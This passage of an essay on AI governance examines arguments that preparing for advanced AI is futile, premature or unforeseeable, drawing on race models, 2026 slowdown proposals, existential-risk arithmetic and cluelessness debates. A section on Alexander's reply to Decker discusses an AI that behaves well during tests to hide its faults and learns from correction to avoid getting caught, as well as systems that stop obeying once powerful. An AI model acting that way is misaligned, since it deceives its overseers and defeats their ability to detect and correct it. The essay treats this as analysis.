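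Nuclear weapons pass that test, since everyone could see their power in 1945, and Barnett and colleagues use them as their main example. Restraint did not prevent the weapons from existing, but it did better at limiting who had them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. South Africa built several and then dismantled them. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945. People who worked on treaties and inspections after 1945 could not eliminate the weapons, but it would be odd to call their work pointless.

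AI resembles both nuclear bombs and encryption. Training a leading model takes huge data centres full of chips that few companies can make, and governments can count and inspect these as they do enriched uranium. But a finished model is a file, and once it leaks, people can copy it as easily as encryption software. Restraint is therefore more likely to work before training than after release, and it will become less likely to work if training gets much cheaper.

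### A race that no competitor wants

Competition could make advanced AI inevitable even if every competitor would prefer that nobody built it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but a catastrophe would ruin both.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two rivals race to deploy advanced AI. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. Whichever deploys, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and leaves each rival with a loss of 1,000.

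| What happens | Expected value to one rival |
|---|---|
| It deploys first | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230 |
| The other deploys first | 0 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −300 |
| Neither deploys | 0 |

Both companies would be better off if neither deployed, but a company that is certain its rival will deploy loses less by deploying first. This remains true if the catastrophe is worse. With a loss of 10,000 from the catastrophe, the first two values would be −2,930 and −3,000, so going first would still be better by 70. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" because the loss from the catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. In Tan's full model, a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

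This result assumes the company is certain that its rival will deploy. If the rival deploys with probability *p*, waiting is worth −300*p*, which is better than −230 whenever *p* is below about 77%. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 model that stable cooperation is possible when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan explains the difference by saying that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, while in Tan's own model the race is under way and each side assumes the other is accelerating.

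Tan also works out how to end the race. One way is to make the winner share the prize. In the simplified example, if the winner had to hand over half, each rival would expect 35 − 300 = −265 whoever went first, so hurrying would bring no advantage. Another is to make a company that causes a disaster pay more than its rivals lose. Nobody could collect the money after human extinction, but Tan argues that the threat could still deter unsafe deployment beforehand. The United States and China would find it very hard to agree on such rules. Still, whether the race in the model is inevitable depends on the rules, which gives people a reason to work on them.

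### How belief in inevitability affects politics

In the simplified race, a company should wait if it thinks its rival has a 70% chance of deploying, but not if it thinks the chance is 90%. Telling both companies that AI is inevitable could therefore start a race that neither would have entered otherwise.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief that advanced AI is inevitable back several decades. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asserted that machines would inevitably transform human life, though he said nobody could yet predict how. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because they had so much to gain from them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the growth of computing power into a law covering the whole history of the universe, and called the result our "destiny". Others,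 such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, said only that the transformation was likely.

Fisher and Severini argue that to be certain advanced AI is inevitable, a person must assume that intelligence does not require biology, that long-run trends will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. They don't think technical expertise can establish any of these. Long extrapolations also have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The AI results of 2026 have made a transformation look much more likely than it did when Fisher and Severini wrote, but their conclusion about competition still holds. They write that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe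 that it is.

The economist Albert Hirschman studied similar claims in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of a reform keep arguing that it will backfire, endanger something valuable, or change nothing. He called the last argument the futility thesis. The Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto, for example, held that a small elite would rule whether or not everyone could vote. Hirschman objected that critics tend to declare a reform futile before anyone has had time to learn from its early failures. He also noticed that progressives have a matching argument, that history is on their side. Barnett and colleagues use both arguments when they say that restraint will fail and invite readers to join the side that is bound to win.

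*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses a series of hearings at which US senators heard the futility thesis applied to AI. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told them that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Unlike a bystander, a senator can propose and vote for a pause, so a senator's prediction that it won't happen helps to bring about that outcome.

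Company leaders can also make advanced AI seem inevitable without explicitly predicting it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines an essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, starts the story of AI when people learned to melt sand and turn it into computer chips. This makes a long series of human choices look like a natural process. Repeating the claim that AI is inevitable is therefore not neutral, though a company that profits from AI may still be right that nobody will stop it.

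### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Individuals often apply the argument to themselves. An engineer may think that if she turns down a job at an AI company, someone else will take it (replaceability), or that one person's contribution is too small to affect the result (thresholds). Either claim can be true without the other.

Suppose the engineer would speed up the company's work by ten days a year and the next-best candidate by eight. If she refuses the job, the company loses only two days a year. Being replaceable makes her effect smaller but rarely reduces it to zero, and the scarcer her skills are, the larger her effect is. Drago mentions that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, which no company would do if the next candidate were nearly as good.

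Replaceability also applies to useful jobs. A person who takes a post in alignment research that someone almost as good would have filled adds only the difference between what the two would achieve. She may do more good by taking a post nobody else wants or starting a project that would not otherwise exist. So anyone who uses replaceability to excuse building dangerous systems should also discount the good done by people who fill popular safety jobs.

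In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) examines what he calls the inefficacy argument. If enough people take a shortcut across a lawn, they will ruin it, but the lawn will look the same whether or not you cross it today. According to the argument, you therefore have no reason to walk round.

A common answer uses expected value. Suppose an AI company will cancel a dangerous project if at least 501 employees sign a letter. You have 1,000 colleagues, so your signature matters only if exactly 500 of them sign. If you have no idea how many will sign, and so treat every number from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 1,001. If cancelling the project is worth $100 to each of a million people, or $100 million in total, your signature is worth about $100,000 on average. Signing is therefore well worth five minutes, even though it will almost certainly change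 nothing.

The chance could also be far smaller. If you know that each colleague has a 60% chance of signing, independently of the others, you would expect about 600 signatures, and the chance of exactly 500 is about 1 in 29 billion. Your signature would be worth a third of a cent. The difference comes entirely from how much you know about the general level of support. In practice people rarely know it so precisely, and one event can change many colleagues' minds at once, so this figure is usually too low. But it isn't safe to assume that the chance is about one in the number of people involved, and it is zero if managers have already decided to ignore the letter.

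Gunnemyr argues that people can have a reason to act even when no single person's act is decisive. On his account, an act can be one of many causes of an outcome, and can bring it closer to happening, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. With 600 signatures, the letter would still succeed if 99 people withdrew, and each signature adds to that margin. This helps explain why people can share responsibility for a result that none of them decided. It is less useful for deciding how to spend a year, because it gives no way to compare the value of a slightly safer margin with that of other work.

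### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing everyone down together. They did not ask their own employers to stop, because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

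Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the risk from building AI depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He called for a slower pace in September and made more specific proposals in November. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

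The company has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

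The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Waiting periods gain more time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and the last column below shows their results.

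| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The pretraining delay gains so little because Anthropic postpones only one training run, while its staff and existing models keep finding better methods. A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up. Gould and Bostock say the gain from this is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

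The figure of two to three days is good evidence that one company gains little time for the world by postponing one training run. A believer in inevitability could quote it as proof that slowing down is hopeless, but the estimate does not cover what would happen if all the leading companies reduced their research together. It also does not measure what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security prevents a thief from stealing the model, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as before.

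Other critics think the measures are too weak, not that slowing down is impossible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants the AI race to stop. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Their disagreement is partly about whether China would accept a deal and keep to it, which the history of aluminium and telephones cannot settle. So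 far the two governments have taken much smaller steps, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his essay.

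## The arguments that later disasters cancel the benefit or that effects cannot be foreseen

Someone can accept that preparation would change how AI develops but doubt that it would do lasting good, either because a later disaster would cancel the benefit or because nobody can tell which precautions help. Philosophers have developed careful versions of both arguments, but their conclusions are too weak to show that preparation is pointless.

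### What surviving one century is worth

The first argument concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of another disaster that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. People who study this risk often think it is high. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by then. An opponent of preparation can argue as follows:

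1. Existential risk is either high in every century or low in every century.
2. If it is high, people who survive this century will soon die in a later disaster, so saving them gains little.
3. If it is low, there is little to prevent.
4. So reducing this century's risk gains little.

David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, supports the second premise with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

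*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. If *f* is 10%, for example, a risk of 20% falls to 18%. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, which comes to *v*/*r*. The programme therefore gains

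*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The formula no longer contains the risk because, in this model, two effects cancel exactly: a higher risk leaves more to prevent, but it also shortens the future that prevention would save. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2%, and removing this century's risk completely gains only one century's worth of value.

The gain is therefore limited in both cases, as the opponent says, but it is not small. A 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth a tenth of a century of life for the whole human race, far more than most public projects achieve. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has "astronomical value", enough to make it vastly more important than fighting poverty or disease. He accepts that the work may still be valuable.

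He also shows that some natural changes to the model don't restore the astronomical figures. If the value of each century grows linearly, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. In the original model, even a programme that cut the risk by 10% in every century forever would add only five-ninths of a century's value.

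### Whether the danger is temporary

The result is very different if the risk is high now but will soon fall. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth *v* for this century plus 999*v* for later ones, or 1,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by 0.2 × *f*, so the gain is 0.2 × *f* × 1,000*v* = 200 × *f* × *v*. This is 200 times the earlier gain, so a 10% cut is worth 20 centuries instead of a tenth of one.

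The opponent's first premise leaves out the possibility that risk is high now but will later fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, and points out that the dangerous period must also be short for reducing today's risk to have much value. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if risk stays at 20% for some time and then falls to 0.1%.

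| Centuries of high risk, including this one | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

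Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts short on detail and thinks familiar forms of progress would be too weak. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a world government, the number of people its leaders had to protect would rise only twentyfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from an economic model that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from new technology. He adds that countries tend to underspend on protection that benefits the whole world. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in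 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine that controlled the Earth.

A footnote in the paper sets aside one further reason, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. This reason is the most important one for anyone deciding whether to prepare for AI. *Duration of the time of perils* reports researcher Carl Shulman's view that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Shulman gives his reasons in a comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum post about the argument. They include cheap detection of dangerous germs, and aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI and enforces treaties for billions of years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that continue year after year, such as nuclear war, from the danger of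 a single transition. Building the first superintelligence may be such a transition. If so, people who got through it would not face the same risk again every century.

These are reasonable grounds for taking the hypothesis seriously, but they are far from proof. Nuclear weapons were once a new technology too, and they are still dangerous eighty years later. Aligned AI that could police the world forever would also have to stay aligned and under responsible control forever.

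But supporters of preparation don't need to be sure that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance of this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by *f* would be worth 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9 times *f* × *v*.

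Thorstad answers that even a small probability needs an argument behind it. The hypothesis requires that a risk which has recently risen will fall almost to zero and stay there forever, and few quantities in nature behave like that. Without a specific reason to expect such a fall, he would put the chance below one in a million. He would also give much less value to a future in which the risk falls but rises again from time to time. His first point is fair, but because he leaves AI aside, he has not shown that the AI-related reasons to expect a lasting fall are weak.

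Another reply to Thorstad is that survival is itself evidence of safety. If humanity is still here in 8,000 years, the risk per century was probably never 20%. That is true, but it supports preparation less than it seems to. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* in either case. Multiplying averages gives a figure fifty times too high. The average risk is about 10%, so the cut removes about one percentage point on average, and surviving this century is worth about 500*v* on average, which gives 5*v*. This is wrong because nearly all the long futures are in the safe case, where there was hardly any risk to remove. For a larger gain, there has to be some chance that the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

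### People who are alive now

Later disasters cannot cancel the benefit to people who would have died in an earlier one. A surgeon who saves a forty-year-old has done something worthwhile even if the patient dies at eighty. Carl Shulman argues in an interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*) that reducing existential risks should be a high priority even for people who place no special value on the distant future. Such disasters could kill billions of people alive today, and he thinks a reasonable amount of money could make them less likely.

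The strength of this case depends on the size of the risk. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. They expect at least 100 trillion future people, so the system would cost $400 per life saved. If only the eight billion people alive today count, it would save 4,000 lives on average, at $5 million each.

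Suppose instead that spending $20 billion on preparing for AI reduced the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, that would save eight million of the people now alive, at $2,500 each. This is comparable to the best health charities, which save about four lives for every £10,000 on the figures that Greaves and colleagues use. Doubts about humanity's distant future could therefore remove most of the case for the asteroid system without removing the case for AI preparation. Whether AI preparation has such a large effect is a separate question, and some people think nobody can know the answer.

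### "No one can foresee those futures"

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea what changes they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks that arguing about AI makes people too pessimistic, because it is easy to imagine destruction but hard to see how a changed world would work.

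Cowen asks whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the unusual stability most Americans have grown up with is ending anyway, and that AI at least offers something in return, so "we should take the plunge". He still supports alignment research and has helped to fund it, so he does not consider all preparation pointless. He objects mainly to restraint. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) describes him as thinking that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

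The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He reduces the argument to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that would not be a good reason to relax.

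Alexander then tries to repair the argument in several ways:

- A defender could say that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the chance that AI will is close to zero. Alexander answers that people could equally compare AI to a new species more intelligent than its predecessor. He counts about a dozen such cases in human evolution, and says that the newcomers wiped out the older species every time.
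- A defender could list a hundred possible futures, only one of which is extinction, and give each a 1% chance. But anyone can make the list longer by inventing scenarios, and nothing guarantees that the items on it are equally likely.
- A defender could demand proof before taking a danger seriously. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic some doctors treated a lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as evidence that it did not happen.

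Alexander is right that ignorance of a danger doesn't make it small, but his rule for complete uncertainty is less convincing. He says people who know nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. The rule assigns 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", which adds up to 150%, although at most one of the three can be true.

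He also doesn't address Cowen's best point, that slowing down has unforeseeable effects too. But the same point counts against Cowen's advice. Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and fears that waiting would let China take the lead. Anyone who thinks the effects of a radical new technology can't be foreseen would have to give up these forecasts along with the forecasts of doom.

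### Cluelessness and unawareness

*Cluelessness*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the effects of actions. The first is simple cluelessness. If you help someone across a road, you delay a driver by a few seconds, which may eventually change who meets whom and which children are born. One of those children could become a dictator, but you are just as likely to prevent a dictator's birth, so you can ignore such effects. The second kind, complex cluelessness, is harder to dismiss because there are definite reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no clear way to weigh them. Alignment research, for example, may make AI systems safer, but it may also make them more useful and bring dangerous ones sooner.

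A range of probabilities, instead of a single number, can represent this sort of ignorance. The country's $5 billion programme is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than half a percentage point. If the evidence is compatible with any gain between one and three points, the programme is worthwhile on every estimate, so the exact figure doesn't matter. If the programme might also backfire, and the range runs from a loss of one point to a gain of three, it is worthwhile on only some estimates. Giving every estimate equal weight would produce an average gain of one point, enough to justify the cost. But a person who is truly clueless has no reason to weight the estimates equally, and so cannot say whether the programme is better than doing nothing.

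Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, takes this much further. People can picture the distant consequences of their actions only in rough outline, and there are others that nobody has thought of. He calls this condition unawareness, and argues from three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, counting everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live, you need a reason to expect its total consequences to be better.
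2. If your understanding of the consequences is rough enough, you have no reason to expect one action's consequences to be better than the other's, or equally good.
3. Everyone's understanding is that rough, for any two actions.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni applies this to a project on AI safety, and finds that it does good on some reasonable estimates and harm on others. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a project makes a takeover by indifferent machines six percentage points less likely, which makes a flourishing future five points more likely and a permanent dictatorship that uses obedient AI one point more likely. If the takeover is worth 0, the flourishing future 100 and the dictatorship −*D*, the project's expected gain is 0.05 × 100 − 0.01 × *D*. The project is worthwhile if *D* is below 500 and harmful if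 it is above. Someone who is unsure whether the dictatorship would be twice or twenty times as bad as the flourishing future is good therefore cannot tell whether the project helps.

Critics often reply that unknown effects cancel out. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, says that the chance of doing unexpected harm balances the chance of doing unexpected good, so people can focus on the effects they can estimate. This reasoning works for the driver at the crossing. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Discovering a new way for a project to backfire should change what you think about dangers you have not discovered, and there is no reason to expect the chances of unexpected good and harm to be exactly equal after such changes.

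Nate Soares, another critic, argues that people have to act anyway, so they should choose the most sensible number they can. DiGiovanni agrees that they have to act but denies that this gives them an impartial reason for one choice over another. That seems right, though a person who must choose may still reasonably prefer a rough best guess to no guide at all.

Another objection is that the argument would also undermine everyday decisions, since nobody knows all the consequences of choosing a school or a job. DiGiovanni replies that people can trust their judgement when they understand well how an action leads to its results and have a record of success in similar cases, but that they have neither when they try to improve the whole future of the universe. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too rough for a best guess to be trustworthy. The Effective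 Altruism Forum published it during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in 2026, as an entry in a competition for critiques of the argument. Another entry, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, rejects the first premise and proposes that people begin with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of estimating total welfare. None of these replies has settled the dispute, and DiGiovanni says he is relatively unsure about the first premise and parts of the second.

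### Doing nothing, and aiming nearer

Even if DiGiovanni is right, an opponent of preparation can't use his conclusion. Failing to prepare for AI also has consequences that nobody can foresee, so an impartial person has no more reason to do nothing than to act. The argument applies equally to preventing climate change, promoting economic growth and persuading people to stop worrying about AI. DiGiovanni accepts that it applies this broadly, but he adds that it doesn't make everything pointless, because people can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion.

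The opponent might answer that the cost of preparing is certain while the benefits are obscure, so it is better to keep the money. But this answer counts the foreseeable cost and ignores all unforeseeable effects. A supporter of preparation can then do the same with the foreseeable benefits. If a $5 billion programme will probably prevent deaths from AI in the next ten years, the comparison should include those deaths as well as the $5 billion.

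Bracketing means setting aside the effects that nobody can judge, and DiGiovanni says that people who accept it should arguably concentrate on near-term problems. Avoiding a catastrophe within a decade would be a natural aim for them. Greaves and colleagues give a different reason for such an aim. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind is blowing around a green. Nobody can predict where the ball will roll, but if it falls into a hole, it will stay there. Extinction is like the hole, so people can have a lasting effect by preventing it, without having to predict everything that happens afterwards.

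These nearer aims may not escape the problem. DiGiovanni objects that bracketing depends on an arbitrary choice of which effects to group together. For example, an official who looks only at accidents over the next ten years might favour a pause in AI development, while one who looks only at medicine over the same period might oppose it because it would delay new treatments. Both are counting effects they think they can foresee. On extinction, he argues that people understand the possible long-term futures too poorly to compare their value, and that trying to steer towards a good one could lead to a worse one.

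These objections are strongest against someone who wants to do what is best for everyone who will ever live. Few governments have that aim. A health ministry can buy a vaccine without working out how it will affect people thousands of years from now, and a government can likewise prepare for AI in order to protect its own citizens.

Even in the near future, it can be uncertain whether a particular measure will protect people. Publishing a test for dangerous abilities could show competitors how to produce them, and a treaty that only some countries sign could help the others get ahead. DiGiovanni's two conditions for trusting a judgement, a good understanding of how the action works and a record of success in similar cases, can help compare such measures. Checking a model for faults before release meets both conditions fairly well, since developers can see which faults they have found and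 have withheld a model because of them. A worldwide ban on training superintelligence meets them less well. Arms control provides some relevant experience, but nobody has tried to enforce such a ban, and its effects would depend on how several rival governments responded.

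## The argument that problems should be fixed when they appear

If the effects of early measures are hard to foresee, it can seem sensible to wait until there is something to see. Engineers often work this way: they build a machine, find out what goes wrong and repair it. Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. AI failures will start small and grow gradually.
2. People will notice them.
3. People will survive the early failures and have time to correct the causes.
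4. Work on a problem is cheaper and better once there is a real example to study.
5. So work on problems that have not yet appeared is premature.

The argument that problems should be fixed when they appear becomes an either-way argument when someone adds that a problem will either appear, and people can fix it then, or never appear, and early work on it will be wasted. Someone can argue this and still accept that AI is dangerous.

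### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has long defended waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he gave two reasons for postponing most work on AI risk. People will know more later about how AI systems work and how businesses use them, and resources saved now will have grown by then. At a return of 5% a year, for example, money doubles in about 14 years. To show how misdirected early work can be, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to build a field of research on nuclear war.

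Hanson thinks most technical failures are like car crashes. Each one is small and kills few people, and they happen often enough for engineers to learn from them. He accepts that engineers sometimes analyse failures that have never happened, as when the designers of a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst. But they work from a specific design, which nobody has for a future AI system.

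His 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* adds that existing institutions can deal with many failures of control. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that took over a company from its owners would pose a familiar problem, since managers can do the same. If a failure could hurt bystanders, the law could require owners to carry insurance. Hanson had similarly pointed out in 2017 that firms and governments are already more powerful than individuals, and that law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control.

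Nicholas Decker, who writes an economics blog, makes the same case in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026) by comparing AI with aviation. Investigators discover that metal fatigue caused a crash, regulators require engine inspections, and that kind of crash becomes rarer. Decker argues that this process needs no grand theory of crashes, and that nobody works on the safety of flying saucers. He writes that "You can't align code that hasn't been written," and says that people who worried about AI in the 2000s pictured a discrete program and failed to anticipate machine learning.

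Some specialists have acted on a similar view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough.

Neither Hanson nor Decker opposes all preparation. Decker praises aviation for testing aircraft before they crash and for building in redundancy. His main target is *AI 2040*, a plan for pausing AI development at a high level of capability and doing alignment research before continuing. A commenter on his post replied that the researchers would then be studying real, very capable systems, which is what Decker recommends. His objection is much stronger against purely theoretical research than against that plan.

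Hanson would always keep perhaps ten to a hundred people working on AI risk, partly so that they can tell others when to start. He also suggested a system for tracking progress. He accepts that people would have to prepare immediately if AI were certain to arrive in a single jump, at a random time about two centuries away on average, because the chance of its arriving next year would be 1 in 200. He thinks such a jump is unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements.

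His case also relied on his 2019 forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. He said that experienced researchers agreed it was not close. Seven years later AI systems are proving famous conjectures and speeding up AI research, so that forecast now looks very poor. His general rule that people should build up a field shortly before they need it still stands, but someone who accepts it and thinks very capable AI may be only a few years away should want to build the field now.

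### Trouble without a sudden leap

Hanson has often asked why anyone who expects gradual progress would hurry. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, drafted a list of answers in 2017:

- Property rights may not protect people once AI systems are far more capable than they are, even if no single system takes over.
- Alignment is an extra requirement that probably makes systems more expensive to design and run. If unaligned systems come first, aligned ones may be unable to compete with them.
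- AI systems could gain control of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but fast for people, leaving little time to solve the problem.
- By the time human-level AI makes the difficulty of alignment obvious, superintelligence may be close, and it could be very good at manipulating what people believe and value.

Dai's list mainly targets the third step of the argument for waiting. Even if every change is small and visible, the whole process could be hard to reverse. A town that loses one shop a year to a distant competitor can see what is happening and may still be unable to stop it. The point about cost looks weaker than it did in 2017, at least for today's models, since Anthropic has greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour with a modest amount of extra training text. The other three points depend on systems that do not exist yet.

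In the discussion that followed, Hanson answered that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they take. A large effort after a clear warning could therefore replace a small one now. Dai replied that this may be true of money but not of researchers. A donor can invest a thousand dollars and have two thousand later, but keeping a scientist out of the field this year does not add two scientists in 2040. A clear warning would also attract a great deal of new money, so a donor who had saved until then would be adding to funding that was already large. Another participant doubted that fifty ordinary physicists could have replaced Einstein.

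Scott Alexander's 2026 reply to Decker disputes the idea that AI failures resemble mechanical ones. He imagines Decker falling into Hell, where slow-witted demons enslave him and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon learns to behave. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them enormous strength. When Decker asks how they will control the copies, they answer that beatings have worked so far, that they can only learn to control strong slaves by owning some, and that slave traders will carry insurance. Decker can see that slaves who obey only because they are weak may stop obeying once they gain strength.

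The story shows how the first two steps of the argument could fail together. Unlike metal fatigue, an AI system that understands how people test it might hide its faults by behaving well during tests. Correcting each visible fault could then teach it to avoid getting caught. The early record would look like steady improvement whether or not the problem was going away.

Decker asks what the difference is between training an AI to write code that works and training it not to kill people. One difference is that developers can let a model write bad code many times and correct it each time. They can't do that with an attempt to seize power that would succeed, so they have to rely on the model's behaviour in milder cases carrying over to more serious ones.

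Alexander's story is an analogy, and current AI systems may not have anything like a slave's settled wish to be free. He places them somewhere between aeroplanes and people. He also mentions research suggesting that misbehaviour learned in one kind of training does not immediately spread to other situations, and he allows that training might produce genuinely good character. His argument therefore shows that success with weak systems is limited evidence about strong ones, not that repairing faults will fail. But the case for waiting depends on that success being good evidence.

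### The Collingridge dilemma and option value

The dispute is an instance of a general problem David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. Later they know the effects, but by then industries, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British Royal Commission on the motor car thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the problems of traffic and pollution, they had built cities around cars.

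Hanson and Decker emphasise how little people know early on, and Dai emphasises how hard change becomes later. Both problems are real, so the dilemma alone does not favour either side. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be mistakes.

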